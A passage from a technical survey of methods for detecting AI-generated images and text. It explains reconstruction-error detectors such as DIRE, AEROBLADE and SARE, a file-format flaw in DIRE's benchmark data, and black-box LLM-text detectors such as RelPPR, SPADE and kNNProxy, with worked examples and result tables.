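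If models changed their own text less than other models' text, the size of the edits would also indicate which model wrote it. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) proposes attributing a text to whichever model changes it least. The Counter Turing Test organisers tried this with six candidate models and got an F1 below 0.09. DNA-GPT was much better at telling pairs of models apart, with AUROCs between 0.87 and above 0.99. Perhaps continuations repeat phrases particular to one model, while polishing reflects tendencies that many models share.

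The newer methods mostly assume that the model rewriting or restoring the text differs from the source model. Gemma-2-9B rewrote every text in the Learn-to-Distance tests and was never the source model, so the high AUROCs show that the two models don't have to match, though not whether a match would help. In the tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the distance function also learned from text by a model other than the one being tested, such as GPT text for the Gemini test. Sun and colleagues likewise report that Disrupt-and-Recover remains robust when the recovery model differs from the source.

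## Reconstruction error in images: DIRE and AEROBLADE

Disrupt-and-Recover scrambles a text and checks how well a model restores it. Image detectors had already used a similar idea, because many image generators can convert an existing picture into another form and back. DIRE (2023) turns the picture into noise and regenerates it, while AEROBLADE (2024) only compresses and decompresses it. Both measure how much the picture has changed.

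The generators in question are mostly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. The model learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A version called DDIM adds no new randomness along the way, so each starting noise leads to exactly one picture.

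Running diffusion on every pixel takes a lot of computation at high resolution. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, instead work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. They use an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder network that expands a latent into an image. The diffusion process produces a new latent and the decoder turns it into the finished image, so every image from such a model has passed through its decoder.

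### DIRE: back to noise and forward again

Because DDIM is deterministic, a program can run it backwards to estimate the noise that would have produced a given picture. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, do this and then run the process forwards to regenerate the picture. Let $z_t=x_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ be the rescaled image, $\sigma_t=\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$ the noise level, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's noise prediction. One step towards noise is

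$$z_{t+1}=z_t+(\sigma_{t+1}-\sigma_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The return step subtracts the same multiple of the noise prediction, but the model now makes that prediction from the noisier image. If the two predictions were equal, the steps would cancel exactly. Suppose a pixel has a rescaled value of 0.40 and the noise level rises by 0.1. A prediction of 0.50 moves the pixel to 0.45. On the way back, a prediction of 0.48 returns it to 0.402, while a prediction of 0.30 leaves it at 0.42. These errors can build up over many steps.

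Wang and colleagues expect the errors to be larger for photographs. Their reasoning resembles the geometric account behind Learn-to-Distance: a photograph has to move further than a generated picture to reach the set of pictures the diffusion model would produce. With $I$ for the inversion to noise and $R$ for the regeneration, the diffusion reconstruction error is

$$\mathrm{DIRE}(x_0)=|x_0-R(I(x_0))|.$$

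DIRE subtracts pixel by pixel, so the result is also an image, called an error map. A standard image classifier then learns to tell the error maps of photographs from those of generated pictures, so DIRE isn't a zero-shot detector.

Wang and colleagues reconstructed images with ADM, an OpenAI diffusion model trained on photographs of bedrooms, using 20 steps in each direction. They trained the classifier on 40,000 real bedroom photographs and 40,000 bedroom images from ADM, then tested it on bedroom images from ADM and seven other diffusion models. Its accuracy averaged 99.9% and never fell below 99.7%. The best of three earlier classifiers, retrained on the same images, averaged 91.6%.

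DIRE also did well on other kinds of images. On pictures of everyday objects, its accuracy was 90.2% for ADM and 97.2% for Stable Diffusion. It reached 99.9% on bedrooms from StyleGAN, an older type of generator that doesn't work by removing noise. Blurring the pictures or compressing them heavily made no difference. The StyleGAN result is surprising because the theory doesn't explain why a diffusion model should reconstruct StyleGAN's pictures easily.

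### AEROBLADE: the autoencoder alone

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, leave out the noise altogether. They pass the picture through a generator's encoder $\mathcal{E}_i$ and decoder $\mathcal{D}_i$ and measure the distance $d$ between the original and the result. Since the user may not know which generator to suspect, they repeat this with several autoencoders and keep the smallest distance:

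$$\Delta(x)=\min_i\; d\big(x,\mathcal{D}_i(\mathcal{E}_i(x))\big).$$

A picture with a distance below a threshold counts as generated, so AEROBLADE, unlike DIRE, is a zero-shot detector.

A toy autoencoder shows why this can work. Each picture is a row of four pixels. The encoder stores the average of each pair, and the decoder writes each average twice. The latent (10, 20) decodes to the picture 10, 10, 20, 20, and encoding and decoding that picture again returns it unchanged. A photograph with pixels 8, 12, 19, 21 has the same two averages, so it also comes back as 10, 10, 20, 20, with a total error of 6.

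The toy example also shows two ways the method can fail. A photograph of a plain wall, with all four pixels equal, is reconstructed perfectly and so looks generated. Another generator's decoder might blend neighbouring pixels and turn the latent (10, 20) into 10, 13, 17, 20. The first autoencoder would return this picture as 11.5, 11.5, 18.5, 18.5. The total error is 6, the same as for the earlier photograph, so this generated picture would look real.

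For the distance, Ricker and colleagues use LPIPS, which feeds both pictures to an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations. The second of the network's five sets of activations worked best. The choice of measure matters a great deal. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures, average precision was 0.98 with this version of LPIPS and 0.57 with the mean squared difference between pixels. (Average precision is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.5 here.)

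The test used 1,000 photographs and 1,000 pictures from each of seven generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion, three of Midjourney, and Kandinsky 2.1. With three autoencoders to choose from, AEROBLADE detected between 96% and 99.9% of each generator's pictures at a false positive rate of 5%. A classifier trained on 400,000 images detected at least 99.9%.

Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but the one from Stable Diffusion 2 gave the smallest reconstruction error for at least 99.5% of Midjourney's pictures. Ricker and colleagues infer that the two autoencoders are similar. But the wrong autoencoder can be nearly useless for detection. Kandinsky's reached an average precision of only 0.54 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1.

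Ricker and colleagues also tried adding diffusion steps to the reconstruction. One or two steps made almost no difference, and more made detection worse. Using all 50 steps gives the kind of reconstruction that DIRE uses. So for latent diffusion models, most of the useful evidence seems to come from the decoder.

Simple areas are easy to reconstruct in any picture, so AEROBLADE is less reliable on logos than on detailed scenes. The error can still help locate generated areas within a picture. When Ricker and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to repaint a rectangle in a photograph, the repainted area had unusually low error.

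### File formats and image sizes

When Ricker and colleagues ran DIRE's published code and classifiers on their own pictures, DIRE labelled almost everything as generated, including the photographs, and its average precision was between 0.46 and 0.51. They found a likely cause in the data that Wang and colleagues had released. The error maps of photographs were saved as JPEGs, which discard some detail and leave faint traces of compression, while those of generated pictures were saved as PNGs, which keep every pixel exactly. The program that saved the maps apparently copied the file type of the original picture, and the photographs had come as JPEGs.

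Two experiments tested this explanation. In the first, the published classifiers were at least 99.6% accurate on the released error maps. Ricker and colleagues then converted the generated pictures' maps to JPEG, at the same quality as the photographs' maps, and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell to about 50% because the classifiers labelled almost everything as real.

The second experiment used no photographs. Ricker and colleagues took 1,000 error maps of images generated by ADM and labelled half of them "real". With every map in PNG format, the classifiers were about 50% accurate, as expected when both halves come from the same model. Saving the "real" half as JPEGs raised accuracy to at least 99.7%.

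File format therefore accounts for nearly all of the published classifiers' accuracy. It would also explain why DIRE seemed to work on StyleGAN and to withstand compression, if the error maps in those tests had the same mismatch. With all the maps in JPEG format, average precision was between 0.52 and 0.67, so the published classifiers had learned at most a weak signal from the errors themselves. Reconstruction error could still be informative, because a classifier that can separate its training examples by compression traces is unlikely to learn much else.

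Other test collections have similar flaws. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, notes that in GenImage, a widely used benchmark, the photographs are JPEGs and the generated pictures are PNGs in a few fixed sizes. Chameleon, a collection of pictures from the web, is worse because a program could classify almost every picture correctly from its width alone. All 14,863 of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is.

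### When generated pictures are harder to reconstruct

DIRE and AEROBLADE both rely on generated pictures having smaller reconstruction errors than photographs. In *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples when they used Stable Diffusion to reconstruct pictures from ADM and from BigGAN, another older generator. Some of these pictures had clearly larger pixel errors than photographs did.

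The assumption still held on average. Kang and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance between pictures and their reconstructions for all eight generators in GenImage, and photographs had a higher average distance than generated images each time. Without extra help, though, the gap was small, so a threshold on the error would misclassify many individual pictures.

Kang and colleagues also retrained DIRE on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with Stable Diffusion as the reconstruction model. This version was more than 99% accurate on two versions of Stable Diffusion and on Wukong, a Chinese text-to-image model, but only 50% to 59% accurate on the other five generators. A detector that had learned only the difference between JPEG and PNG should have detected the pictures from those five generators too, so this version of DIRE must have learned something more specific to Stable Diffusion and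 Wukong. That could be a trace of the generator or something as simple as the size of the pictures.

The threshold caused part of the failure. On pictures from GLIDE, an early OpenAI diffusion model, DIRE's accuracy was 59% but its AUROC was 0.90. It usually ranked a GLIDE picture as more suspicious than a photograph, but it still scored most GLIDE pictures below the threshold. On BigGAN's pictures the AUROC was only 0.61, so a better threshold would not have helped much.

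### FIRE: removing the hardest details

One response is to look for the details that autoencoders fail to restore. Any picture can be split into patterns of different fineness, called frequencies. Low frequencies carry the overall colours and shapes, and high frequencies carry noise and sharp edges. *FIRE* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the reconstruction errors of photographs resemble the middle frequencies.

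FIRE trains a small network to find this middle band and remove it from the picture. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder then reconstructs both the original and the filtered version, and a classifier compares the two error maps. Removing the band should reduce the error a lot for a photograph but change it less for a generated picture, which has less of this detail.

On the data from the DIRE paper, FIRE averaged 100% accuracy, but AEROBLADE and Chu and colleagues' retrained DIRE also averaged at least 98%, so this test hardly separates the methods. AEROBLADE's score is suspiciously good because its AUROC was at least 0.98 even for ADM, which generates pixels directly and has no autoencoder. Compression or other differences between the real and generated images may have raised the score.

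A harder test used five newer generators, including DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Chu and colleagues trained the detectors on pictures from one generator and tested them on all five. The average AUROCs were:

| Training pictures | FIRE | FakeInversion | AEROBLADE | DIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Kandinsky 3 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

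The FakeInversion detector gives its classifier the original picture as well as the estimated noise and the reconstruction. FIRE was better than its rivals but still not very good. Even after training on DALL·E 3's pictures, it reached only 0.78 on new pictures from DALL·E 3, so unfamiliar generators weren't the only difficulty.

### SARE: reconstruction from a caption

Kang and colleagues' own method, semantic-aware reconstruction error (SARE), relies on the content of the picture. A captioning model first describes it in about six words. Stable Diffusion then adds noise to the picture's latent, for 25 of a possible 50 steps, and removes it again with the caption as a guide. The guidance is strong. At each step, the program uses

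$$7.5\,\epsilon_{\text{caption}}-6.5\,\epsilon_{\text{no caption}},$$

where the two terms are the model's noise predictions with and without the caption. This exaggerates whatever the caption contributes.

The idea is that a short caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, so the model fills in the rest differently. When a photograph of a dog running in snow was reconstructed, the result showed a visibly different dog. A generated picture often contains little beyond what its prompt describes, so a caption covers it better and it changes less when reconstructed. With captions, the average LPIPS distance was 0.34 for photographs and 0.25 for generated pictures, a much wider gap than without them.

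Captions averaging 71 words barely narrowed the gap, from 0.094 to 0.092, although longer captions should narrow it if photographs change because of missing details. Kang and colleagues conclude that even a long description can't capture a photograph's fine detail. Another possible explanation is that GenImage's generated pictures are unusually simple, because their prompts were just the names of objects. Pictures made from long, detailed prompts would test the idea better.

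SARE averaged 93.2% accuracy on GenImage after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, compared with 80.2% for AEROBLADE and 70.4% for DIRE. SARE builds on an existing detector, DRCT, which reached 88.8% by itself, so the added error map contributed 4.4 percentage points. SARE's accuracy was 71.5% on an older collection of images mostly from non-diffusion generators. Moderate JPEG compression lowered its GenImage accuracy to 79.1%.

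SARE took 1.6 seconds per picture, compared with 2.7 for DIRE and 0.9 for AEROBLADE. A faster reconstruction model that removes the noise in one step cut SARE's time to 0.8 seconds but lowered its accuracy to 91.5%.

### The exact decoder

Pandey tested how closely the detector's autoencoder has to match the generator's. The detector again passes each picture through an autoencoder, but measures the change with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, instead of LPIPS. DINOv3 converts the picture and its reconstructed copy into lists of numbers, and the detector calculates the angle between the two lists. A small angle suggests the picture came from that autoencoder's decoder.

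With the exact decoder, this method caught between 94% and 100% of the pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a false positive rate of 5%. With nearly identical versions of the same decoders, it caught between 7% and 42%. In one example, an SDXL picture changed three times as much under version 0.9 of the autoencoder as under version 1.0. Pandey identified the matching SDXL version only after seeing the results, so that case is weaker evidence than the others. Text detectors have a similar problem when the scoring model isn't the source model, but few of the text results show such a steep drop between closely related models.

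The trace is also easy to damage. Pandey trained another detector on 5,000 photographs and their autoencoder copies, without any generated pictures. It caught 87.5% of GenImage's generated pictures at a 5% false positive rate, slightly more than a detector trained on 162,000 of them. But the detectors trained on copies lost 19 to 27 percentage points when a picture was resized once and saved as a JPEG, or slightly blurred. The detector trained on generated pictures, which relies more on content, lost at most 8. Websites routinely resize and compress uploaded pictures, so such losses are likely in ordinary use.

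Blur can also cause false positives, since an autoencoder's copies are slightly smoother than the originals. Pandey therefore included blurred photographs in the training data, labelled as real. Without them, the detector wrongly flagged between 13% and 40% of degraded photographs.

### How these methods now compare

In August 2026, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, compared DIRE and AEROBLADE with several other detectors. The detectors that needed training learned from 2,000 photographs and 2,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3. One test covered that generator and ten unfamiliar sources, including pictures from social media. Another used eight newer generators, such as GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana, after training on pictures from the generator Flux. It had two parts, one meant to isolate pixel-level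 traces and the other to isolate implausible content. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Detector | Eleven sources, average | Worst unfamiliar source | Newer generators, pixel traces | Newer generators, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | 76.4 | 66.0 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| AEROBLADE | 83.5 | 47.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| UnivFD | 86.6 | 70.3 | 87.8 | 96.9 |
| LHSDet | 96.4 | 85.3 | 94.3 | 98.1 |

UnivFD classifies pictures with features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. LHSDet, Yao and colleagues' own detector, combines full-resolution patches, a view of the whole picture and a written caption, and a language model then classifies the picture as real or not. Both reconstruction methods did better than three classifiers that detect pixel-level artefacts, which averaged about 62% on the eleven sources, but worse than the best detectors built on large pretrained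 vision models.

AEROBLADE did worst on SDXL, probably because SDXL's autoencoder isn't one of the three in its original version. It was 99.4% accurate on DALL·E 3, whereas Chu and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.56 for the same generator. Image handling may explain much of the difference. Yao and colleagues cropped these pictures without shrinking them, while Chu and colleagues reduced every picture to 256 pixels on its shorter side. Yao and colleagues' photographs were also uncompressed and high-resolution, so they probably had much of the fine detail that AEROBLADE treats as a sign of a real picture.

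Small choices like these can decide which detector performs better. In one of Pandey's tests, the photographs had to be the same size as the generated pictures. The detector trained on autoencoder copies beat its rival by 4.4 percentage points when Pandey shrank the photographs, but lost by 9.7 points when Pandey cropped them.

Ordinary classifiers also do worse on images from new generators. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five classifiers on human paintings and on artwork from two older diffusion models, then tested them on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The prompts for these pictures were derived from real paintings to keep the subjects and styles similar. The classifiers mistook many of the new pictures for human work, though they still rarely flagged real paintings. The CLIP-based classifier did best. Thakur and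 colleagues point out that someone without technical skill can avoid detection by using a newer generator.

Detectors increasingly combine reconstruction with other evidence. *RED* (2026) combines features of the original picture with evidence from a series of coarse-to-fine reconstructions, and had the highest average accuracy across six benchmarks among the detectors compared. Pandey found that adding the autoencoder trace to a content-based detector improved it on all three benchmarks tested, without raising false alarms on degraded photographs.

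## Detection when the source model and the prompt are unknown

Pandey's image detector lost most of its accuracy when it used a slightly different version of the generator's decoder. Someone checking a suspicious essay or review is usually in a worse position, because they don't know which model might have written it. Most such text is also instruction-conditioned, meaning that a model wrote it in answer to a prompt that the detector doesn't have.

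### The October 2026 experiment

Wang, Rushing and colleagues recreated this situation in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (October 2026). They took human writing from seven datasets: two of news, two of encyclopaedia text, and one each of stories, answers to general questions and answers to biomedical questions. They then had five instruction-trained models, with 7 to 119 billion parameters, write their own versions. For news and encyclopaedia text, they gave the models the first 30 tokens of the original and asked for about 150 more words. For the other datasets, they asked for a story or an answer.

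The detectors had only the finished text. They scored it with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model from Alibaba, and methods that need two models used its base and instruction-trained versions. The researchers trimmed each human text and its machine counterpart to the same length, usually around 200 tokens, so that length gave nothing away. The average AUROCs over all datasets and source models were:

| Detector | AUROC |
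|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.812 |
| Likelihood | 0.772 |
| LastDE | 0.762 |
| Binoculars | 0.599 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.588 |
| LastDE++ | 0.464 |
| DNA-GPT | 0.445 |

LastDE measures how varied a text's sequence of token probabilities is. LastDE++ adjusts that score by comparing the text with alternatives sampled from the scoring model.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the usual one. Entropy alone was the best of the established methods here, although it did no better than guessing in the tests that introduced Fast-DetectGPT. Using scoring models from the same family as the source model didn't help much. Binoculars, with two Qwen3.5 models as its scoring models, reached 0.72 on text from Mistral Small 4 but only 0.62 on text from Qwen3.5-35B.

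To measure the effect of the prompt, Wang, Rushing and colleagues also had OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, continue the same human openings without any instruction. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.715 on those continuations and 0.515 on the instructed text, so the instruction lowered it by 0.2. But 0.715 is already far below the scores above 0.9 in Fast-DetectGPT's original tests, so something besides the instruction must also have lowered it.

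### Why the two-model detectors failed

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flag a text when its surprisal is well below the cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal one scoring model assigns to the other's predictions. In the October experiment, adding an instruction lowered the cross-entropy of machine text but hardly changed its surprisal. The gap shrank, and the scores of machine text moved closer to those of human text.

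Some made-up averages, in nats per token, show the effect:

| | Human text | Machine text, no instruction | Machine text, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first model | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Divergence between the models | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy (sum of the two) | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Surprisal | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy minus surprisal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Surprisal divided by cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

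Either part of the cross-entropy, the divergence or the entropy, can shrink. On the *CNN/Daily Mail* news articles and one of the encyclopaedia datasets, the divergence fell most, meaning that the two models' predictions became more alike. On the other encyclopaedia dataset and the general answers, the entropy fell most, meaning that the first model's predictions were more concentrated. Both fell on the BBC news articles. The surprisal rose only on the stories. Wang, Rushing and colleagues attribute this to the hidden prompts, which led the model to write more varied stories.

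The table also suggests why entropy did so well. In the made-up figures, the instruction widens the entropy gap between human and machine text from 0.3 to 0.5 but narrows the gap in the difference score from 0.4 to 0.1. Machine text has both lower surprisal and lower expected surprisal, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. The results on general answers fit this explanation, with entropy reaching 0.93 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.53.

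The two-model detectors worked much better with access to the source model. In the white-box tests, the source model and its base version did the scoring, still without the prompt. Binoculars rose from an average of 0.57 to 0.90 and Fast-DetectGPT from 0.56 to 0.76 on four of the source models. The tests excluded the fifth, Mistral Small 4, because it has no matching base model. The source model gives high probabilities to its own text and the base model doesn't, which restores the difference between their scores. Fast-DetectGPT's results varied by source model, with 0.93 on text from OLMo-3-7B but 0.47 on text from Gemma 4, a Google model.

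### Why regeneration failed

DNA-GPT and LastDE++ draw new text from a model and use it as a standard of comparison. The source model wrote its text by drawing each token from

$$p_{\text{source}}(x_i\mid \text{prompt},\,x_{<i}),$$

whereas the detector draws from $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$, with no prompt. Suppose that a user asks for an explanation of whistling kettles for a six-year-old, ending with a safety warning. Halfway through the answer, the source model is still working from that request. A detector that continues from the same point has only the text so far, and may go on to discuss steam pressure or the history of kettles. Its new endings then differ from the real one even if the same model wrote both. Wang, Rushing and colleagues call this difference the prompt conditioning gap.

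Their best evidence is that the score falls from 0.762 for LastDE to 0.464 for LastDE++, which differs mainly in its use of sampled text. LastDE++ averaged only 0.42 in the white-box tests, so having the source model didn't help. A more direct test would be to give the detector the prompt and see whether its accuracy recovers.

The results for DNA-GPT are less clear. Its average score on the four source models in the white-box tests rose from 0.44 to 0.71 when it regenerated the endings with the source model, so using the wrong model hurt it at least as much as lacking the prompt. The texts were also roughly 900 characters long, slightly shorter than those for which Yang and colleagues consider the method reliable. With the right model and longer texts, DNA-GPT had worked well on GPT-4's answers without the prompts.

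### RelPPR: peaks in the entropy

Wang, Rushing and colleagues propose a detector that needs only one scoring model and no sampling. It is based on uniform information density, a psycholinguistic theory that people spread information fairly evenly so that readers can keep up. Text from language models, by contrast, alternates between predictable stretches and a few points where it could go several ways, often at words such as "however". The entropy of machine text should therefore have sharper peaks.

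The detector computes the entropy $h_i$ at each token and finds every peak, meaning a token whose entropy is higher than that of both neighbours. It then measures how far the peak stands out. From the peak, it looks left and right until it reaches a higher entropy or the end of the text, and notes the lowest entropy on each side. The peak's prominence is its height above the higher of those two low points. The score, the relative peak prominence rate or RelPPR, is

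$$\mathrm{RelPPR}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{peaks}}\mathrm{Prom}(t)}{\sum_i h_i}.$$

Two five-token texts can have the same total entropy of 11 but different scores. Suppose the first has entropies of 1, 4, 2, 3 and 1. The peak of 4 has a prominence of 3, because the lowest point on both sides is 1. The peak of 3 has a prominence of 1, because the entropy falls only to 2 between it and the higher peak. The prominences add up to 4, so the score is 4/11, or 0.36. If the second text has entropies of 2, 2.5, 2, 2.5 and 2, each of its peaks has a prominence of 0.5, so it scores 1/11, or 0.09, and looks less machine-like than the first.

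RelPPR averaged 0.871 in the black-box tests, the highest of any method, and reached 0.97 on general answers and 0.96 on stories. Much of this performance comes from dividing by the entropy. The peaks alone averaged 0.597, about the same as Binoculars, while low entropy alone reached 0.812, so including the peaks adds about 0.06.

On biomedical answers, RelPPR scored 0.563, below entropy's 0.703. Wang, Rushing and colleagues suggest that specialised terms give human technical writing the same sharp peaks as machine text, and they warn that technical writers could be falsely accused. Another possible cause is the length of the answers, which averaged about 33 tokens and so had few peaks to measure. Most of the established detectors, including entropy, likelihood and Binoculars, also had their lowest score on these answers. The experiment included no long biomedical texts, so it can't separate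 the two explanations.

### The same detectors with other scoring models

Other studies have found that Binoculars works well on prompted text. The October experiment contains a large part of the explanation, because Wang, Rushing and colleagues repeated the black-box test on OLMo-3.1-32B's text with nine different scoring models. Two studies published within a few months of it, by Bao, Ren and colleagues in August and *SPADE* in November, also changed the scoring models while keeping the texts the same. These are average AUROCs:

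| Study | Scoring models | Binoculars | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Rushing and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| | Falcon-7B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Bao, Ren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| | Falcon-7B | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| *SPADE* | Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| | Falcon-7B | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Entropy beat Binoculars in all three studies when the scoring models were Qwen models, but Binoculars won every time with Falcon-7B, the model that Hans and colleagues originally chose for it. In the October experiment, replacing Qwen3.5-2B with Falcon-7B raised Fast-DetectGPT's score from 0.52 to 0.83 and cut RelPPR's from 0.89 to 0.60. The October ranking of detectors therefore holds for Qwen3.5-2B and several other recent scoring models, including Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, but not for every scoring model that a user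 might reasonably choose.

In the August comparison, the choice of scoring model affected Binoculars more than the type of prompt did. With Llama-3-8B as the scoring model, Binoculars scored 0.98 on answers to direct prompts and 0.96 on answers to prompts that supplied human examples or asked for a human style. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 0.74 and 0.70. Binoculars ran without the prompts in all of these tests, so a missing prompt doesn't by itself make it fail.

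Scores also depend on the kind of text. In *SPADE*, Binoculars with Falcon-7B ranged from 0.99 on creative writing to 0.55 on a set of short texts labelled "harmful". The age of the source models may also affect scores. In the August comparison, the responses to direct prompts came from models released in 2023, while the October experiment used models from 2025 and 2026. Even with Falcon-7B, Binoculars scored only 0.83 on OLMo-3.1-32B's text, well below its usual scores on older models.

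Wang, Rushing and colleagues analysed the effect of instructions with the Qwen3.5-2B models, so these studies don't show whether Falcon-7B's cross-entropy would shrink in the same way.

### Why Qwen models suit one score and not another

*SPADE* suggests that Qwen3-8B's training as a hybrid reasoning model may have changed the likelihood patterns that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT rely on. A related possible cause is that some newer scoring models were trained on a lot of machine-written text. A model that predicts such text well should give it a surprisal close to the model's expected surprisal, as it does with its own samples. The difference between the two would then be near zero for both machine and human text. The entropy would still be lower for machine text, which is easier to predict.

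This would explain both why entropy did well and why the two-model scores did poorly, but none of the three studies tested it. The age of the scoring model also can't fully explain the results, because Binoculars did much better with Llama 3.2 than with Qwen2.5, and both models date from 2024.

### Does a smaller scoring model work better?

When the source model is unknown, the evidence gives little support for choosing the largest available scoring model on the assumption that it would be closest to a strong modern model. In DetectGPT's cross-scoring test, the largest of the three models was the worst at scoring the others' text. Bao, Ren and colleagues found that Binoculars averaged 0.90 with Llama-3.2-1B and 0.86 with Llama-3.1-8B. In the October experiment, Binoculars scored 0.52 with Qwen3.5-2B, 0.53 with the 9B version and 0.47 with the 35B version.

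Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, tested plain perplexity with five older models, which ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The texts were answers to questions, and the detectors didn't have the questions. These are the AUROCs:

| Scoring model | ChatGPT's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.905 | 0.928 |
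| GPT-2 XL | 0.892 | 0.931 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.900 | 0.926 |

Smaller models did slightly better on ChatGPT's answers and slightly worse on Mistral's. The differences were small, so a small model is a sensible choice mainly because it costs less to run.

The machine answers were far easier to predict than the human ones. Under GPT-2 Small, the median perplexity was 11 for ChatGPT's answers and 44 for people's. Mistral's answers were replies to questions from the same Reddit forum that the October experiment used. In that experiment, likelihood under Qwen3.5-2B reached 0.90, close to the figures in the table, even though the source models were much newer. Plain likelihood may therefore be fairly dependable on explanatory answers, even if it is weaker elsewhere.

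Plain entropy is harder to recommend because even the direction of its signal can change. *SPADE* set each detector's threshold on one collection of texts and tested it on two others. With Llama-3.1-8B or Falcon-7B as the scoring model, entropy ranked human texts as more machine-like than machine texts in the first collection, so there was no usable threshold. On RAID, entropy scored with Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.71, so someone who checked only RAID would miss the reversal.

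### SPADE: learning a substitute for the prompt

A detector can also learn a substitute for the missing prompt. EchoPrompt uses a fixed introduction, while *SPADE* trains two soft prompts, one for machine text and one for human text. A soft prompt is a list of vectors like those a language model uses internally to represent tokens, but the vectors needn't correspond to actual words. Training adjusts the 64 vectors in each of SPADE's prompts and leaves the language model unchanged.

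To score a text $x$, the detector computes

$$\log q(x\mid c_{\text{machine}})-\log q(x\mid c_{\text{human}}),$$

where $q$ is the scoring model's probability and the two $c$ terms are the soft prompts. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. This has the same form as the logarithm of the ideal ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with a learned estimate for both halves.

SPADE trains each soft prompt to make texts of its own kind more probable, and to make them more probable than texts of the other kind by a set margin. Without the margin requirement, a prompt could raise the probability of human and machine texts together just by improving the model's predictions. Removing this requirement lowered SPADE's AUROC on RAID from 0.96 to 0.80.

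The training texts came from nine families of instruction-trained models, which had continued, polished or rephrased human writing. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, SPADE reached 0.98 on EvoBench, a test set covering successive versions of several models, and 0.96 on RAID. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 93% of the machine texts in EvoBench and 84% in RAID. Binoculars did best with Llama-3.1-8B, catching 57% and 70%. It did badly with Qwen3-8B, but SPADE's results with the same model suggest that the problem is how Binoculars uses the model's probabilities, not a lack of information in them.

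SPADE can work well without varied training data. It averaged 0.96 on EvoBench after training on only 500 pairs of human and machine texts, with all the machine texts from a single model family. It does worse on text from base models, perhaps because its training data included none. On RAID, its AUROC was 0.94 for the instruction-trained versions of three models and 0.78 for their base versions.

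### kNNProxy: moving the scoring model closer to the source

Another approach is to correct the scoring model's probabilities so that they resemble the source model's. DALD does this through further training. Glimpse instead gets the probabilities of the most likely next words from the company's service and estimates the rest. Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *kNNProxy* that Glimpse depends on what the company chooses to provide, and that the GPT-4 probabilities it used are no longer available.

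Their method needs neither training nor probabilities from the source model. It starts with a collection of text from the suspected model or similar ones. For every position in that collection, it stores the scoring model's internal representation of the preceding context, together with the token that came next. When it checks a new text, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one, known as the nearest neighbours, and uses the tokens that followed them as a second prediction. The corrected distribution is a weighted average,

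$$\hat{\pi}=\lambda\,\pi_{\text{scoring}}+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{neighbours}},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Closer neighbours count for more.

Suppose that after "The kettle began to" the scoring model gives "boil" a probability of 0.5 and "whistle" 0.25. The detector finds four equally close neighbours in the source model's text, three followed by "whistle" and one by "boil". With $\lambda=0.5$, the corrected probabilities are 0.5 for "whistle" and 0.375 for "boil". Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT can then use these probabilities instead of the originals.

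Neighbours from the wrong subject could worsen the prediction, so a version called mixture of proxies keeps a separate store for each subject and picks the one that best matches the text. The method also sets a minimum log probability for each token, so a few very improbable tokens can't dominate the score.

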